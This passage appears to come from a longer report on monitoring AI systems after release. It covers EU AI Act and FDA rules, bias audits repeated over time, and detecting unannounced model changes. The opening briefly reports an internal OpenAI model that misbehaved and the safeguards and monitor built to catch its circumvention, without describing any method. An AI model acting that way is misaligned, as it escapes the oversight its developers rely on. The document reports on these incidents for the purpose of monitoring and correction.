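The team then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

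This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gave no numbers for the replay. It also tested the safeguards on situations like those that had led it to build them, so the safeguards could still miss new kinds of incidents. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, and it would need to rerun the replay after each adjustment.

The two cases needed different responses partly because OpenAI had different alternatives. It could give ChatGPT's users an earlier GPT-4o that did almost the same job. Its earlier models stopped sooner on long tasks, so returning to them would have lost the ability that made the new model useful. A pause also disrupted few people while only some staff had access. If OpenAI had first released the long-running model to millions of people, it would have had to choose between interrupting their work and leaving a known fault in place.

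### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. These systems include software for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027.

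Waiting for complaints would therefore not be enough. According to the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose of this monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. But Article 72 doesn't specify how many errors should trigger a repair, or when retraining is better than withdrawal, so the provider still has to make the kind of calculation that the recogniser's supplier faced.

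Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a speech recogniser trained on every transcript that nurses left uncorrected, it would learn its own mistakes from nurses who were too busy to fix them, and it could get steadily worse for those nurses.

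In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main high-risk rules, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates.

The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so its monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed sections apply, because they contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers must monitor their systems against.

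Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with an old hiring model might therefore prefer a small fix to a thorough redesign, even if the redesign would remove more bias. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

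The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to look for bias. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a team needs to know who belongs to which group, and EU law tightly restricts using this data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

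In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that complies with the law.

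The 2024 version of the FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks. For software that examines photos of skin, a plan might allow retraining on pictures from new phone cameras, provided that accuracy doesn't fall for any skin tone.

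Under such a plan, the manufacturer must decide what counts as an acceptable update before it has a new model it wants to release. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. If a search finds that the skin software fails on patients with tattoos, and the repair needs a kind of input the plan doesn't mention, the manufacturer may need a new submission. Until the repair is ready, it could warn doctors about the failure or tell them not to use the software on tattooed skin.

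## How long a finding stays true

A test result describes one version of a system on one date. Suppose the hospital's supplier installs the finetuned recogniser in March, and a test that month finds serious errors in 6% of bedside notes from nurses with the affected accent. By November, that figure could be wrong for any of three reasons.

The inputs may have changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the right output for a given input. New bedside alarms would cause data drift. A new hospital rule that doses must appear as numerals would cause concept drift, because a transcript that was right in March would now be wrong. Studies the paper cites show that both kinds of drift can make clinical prediction models significantly worse if nobody rechecks them regularly.

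The supplier may also have changed the model's settings, moved it to different hardware, or replaced it with another model. The product can keep its name after any of these changes, and the hospital may not find out.

### The same model, served differently

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For weeks, users' reports of the problem were hard to tell from ordinary complaints.

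According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problems with its programming assistant in spring 2026 came from the software around the models. The company had lowered the assistant's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm from the instruction. Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests included one on which it lowered the scores of two models by 3%. Customers who used the same models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected, so a test run through the API would have missed the problems.

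### A bias audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a bias finding stays true over time. Language models played a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for a language-learning tool, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested two genders and six origins. Three of the universities were classed as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three as non-elite (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining the names and universities gave 216 founders. Each model judged each founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls per model.

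Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026. In the last round, each model judged six pitches. The tests totaled 46 runs and 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs with the original pitch, with effect sizes (d) from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. Across the six pitches in October, the effect was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically significant in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

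By September 2026, providers had retired two of the original four models, and a third model was no longer available on the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. When Facchini sent it the same prompts as the year before, the advantage for elite founders had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000 (d from 0.47 to 0.37). An earlier advantage for founders with French names (d = 0.30) had disappeared.

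A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but the evidence for any single change is weaker. None was significant after correction for multiple tests when Facchini treated the 36 names as the independent units, which is the right approach if the result should hold for other names. That test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.18 or more in the elite effect, so it would probably have missed a real fall of 0.10.

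The measurements may also vary from run to run. GPT-4.1 gave almost the same result five weeks later (d = 0.38), but Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, although its name did not change. That shift is larger than GPT-4.1's over a year. Facchini ran each model only once per date with the original pitch, so the study can't show how much of these changes is ordinary variation.

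### Version drift and product drift

Facchini uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider serves an unchanged model, as in the two Anthropic episodes. "Product drift" means that the provider removes the model or serves a different one under the same name. For example, since 8 October 2026 Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Providers usually document the date of product drift but rarely that of version drift. OpenAI, for instance, says only that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output.

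A user can't tell from the outputs alone which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found no changes in 19 OpenAI services tracked in the second half of 2025. But the tracking covers only the first few months of Facchini's year, so a change could have come later.

Facchini also compared each of the four older models with its provider's newer one.

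| Provider | Elite advantage, older model | Elite advantage, successor | d, older model | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

A bias can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Mistral's successor gave elite founders a slightly smaller advantage in euros, but the standardized effect size (d) more than doubled because the model's amounts varied much less.

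In DeepSeek's successor, the bias shifted from how much money founders got toward whether they got any. Among funded founders, the elite advantage shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

The overall pattern of effects differed between the older and newer model in all four pairs. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite effect remained significant after correction across all the pairs. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but the models in each of the other pairs a year apart, so version drift or other changes over that year may account for some of the differences in those pairs.

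### Can a bias belong to a whole class of models?

Facchini argues that a whole class of models favours founders from elite universities, probably because the models all learned from similar records of past investor decisions. But the evidence comes from one model on one date. A regulator could be right that such models favour these founders and still rely on a figure that no longer describes the model in use.

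The study supports this for one simulated task. The models saw the same pitch of about 60 words for every founder, so they had little besides the name and university to tell founders apart. A real fund would also have accounts, references and interviews. An elite degree might predict success, and Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, and predicted in advance only that the elite effect would appear across different pitches.

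Other studies give reasons not to extend the argument to every bias. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), models showed bias when making decisions about people but not when summarising text. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compares eleven models and finds that the most biased had 8.1 times the average bias of the least biased. Llama-4-Maverick had little bias on religion, gender or race. In *RupeeBias* (2026), which covers economic advice in India, the groups that benefited differed between models and between English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

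A bias can also shrink and return. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had each model invent 10,000 people and measured how strongly their name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with their job, education, interests and social class. The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. The stereotypes themselves also changed. GPT-5 gave 22% of the lesbian characters jobs in IT, while the earlier GPT models averaged 3.7%. Identity and occupation remained associated, but a test for one particular stereotype could have given the opposite result one model generation later.

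To show that a bias has gone, a team should decide in advance how large a gap it would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a real effect. With a limit of d = 0.1, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on a pitch for energy-saving sensors, where the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.04, but fail on the original pitch, where it ran from 0.12 to 0.22. The team would also need to repeat the runs, try other tasks and check both the decisions and the amounts, in case the bias has moved as it did with DeepSeek.

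### Tests that outlive a model

If similar models share weaknesses, tests written for one should help find failures in another. Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest to collect neutral statements about identity for testing Microsoft's sentiment classifier, then ran the same statements on Google's. Most topics revealed failures immediately. The immigration topic revealed none until AdaTest suggested another round of tests, when Google's classifier rated "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. Amazon's classifier passed the enlarged set of immigration tests, but one more round found failures such as "I am a DREAMer", a term for people who came to the United States as children without legal status.

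They even tested translation systems on topics from the sentiment tests. In one case, a system translated "I don't recommend this dish" from English into the Portuguese for "I highly recommend this dish". These demonstrations don't include failure rates, so they don't show how often tests transfer. But they suggest that a team should save its topics as well as its failing sentences, because a new model may pass every old sentence and still fail on new sentences about the same topic.

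A saved test set loses value once someone trains a model on it. Suppose the old recogniser makes serious errors on 30 of 200 saved recordings. The supplier trains on all 200, and the new version makes serious errors on 4 of them (2%), but on 16 of 200 fresh recordings of the same kind (8%). The saved set now understates its serious error rate by a factor of four. Picking the best of 50 versions by their scores on the saved recordings causes a milder form of the same problem, as do repeated submissions to a bias bounty.

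The saved recordings are still useful for catching regressions. If a model fails a case on which it was trained, something has clearly gone wrong, while a pass means much less. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set in which conditions have changed. It also suggests a simple measure of how much the system's behaviour has changed:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

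g is the type of outcome for a request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Suppose that among 400 requests, the new version declines 12 that the old one answered and answers 8 that the old one declined. The new version declines only four more requests overall, a rise of 1 percentage point, but 20 outcomes changed, so D is 20/400 = 5%, and someone can read those 20 cases. D doesn't count a change from a right answer to a wrong one, so the team has to check correctness separately.

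### When to test again

A team can test at fixed intervals or whenever something changes. New York City's law on hiring software lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. If the model changes on a random day in that year, the audit will describe the wrong version for six months on average. Facchini therefore proposes a new audit after each change. But a team can respond only to changes it knows about, so testing at fixed intervals is still useful.

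| What changed | What could trigger a new test | Why regular tests are still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new ward, microphone or group of users | Speech, staff and habits also change gradually |
| Service | A release note or an automatic change alarm | Providers don't announce every change |
| Model | A retirement notice or redirect | A notice may arrive late or go unread |

The provider is best placed to test because it can do so before making a change. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the instructions in its programming assistant. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the same control over changes, so it can also test first.

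Customers who rent a model depend on notice from the provider. OpenAI's documentation states a six-month notice period for generally available models, but the company gave three months for GPT-4.1. Mistral also stated six months and gave three. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. In the EU, a company that sells a hiring system built on such a model may have a legal duty to monitor the system, but Facchini reads the AI Act as setting no notice period for the model's provider.

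*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how customers can write down what the model must do, group their tests by risk, and set a pass mark for each group. For a programming assistant, that might be 95% for code that works with a database and 100% for correctly formatted output. If a new model misses any mark, customers don't adopt it until someone has reviewed the failures. This works when they can choose between named versions. If the provider changes the service behind the current name, customers can only detect failures after the change, and they then need another model or a manual process to fall back on.

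In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect that the provider made an unannounced change, but the failure may have been chance, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. Customers should run each test several times before blaming the provider.

Outsiders can also detect unannounced changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of text in the reply. They treated a sudden shift in the average probabilities as a suspected change, and found 37. They asked some providers about these changes, but none would explain them. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method needs these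 probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned them.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected model changes by finding prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first words in its reply. A tiny change to the model can make one of those words stop appearing. Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected an old Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

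These alarms show that something has changed, but not whether anyone is worse off, so they are best used to trigger a fuller test. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly check would have encountered it about once every five days (24 × 0.008 ≈ 0.19 times a day). An alarm on the API would also have missed the changes to the programming assistant, so customers need to send test requests by the same route as their users.

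Later comparisons also depend on good records. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the files from 2025 still existed, but had not recorded which model the service reported using that year. The hospital should store its test recordings with the date, the settings, the scoring rules and the version the supplier's software reports. Otherwise, if the error rate in November is 9% instead of 6%, nobody will be able to tell whether the recogniser or the test has changed.
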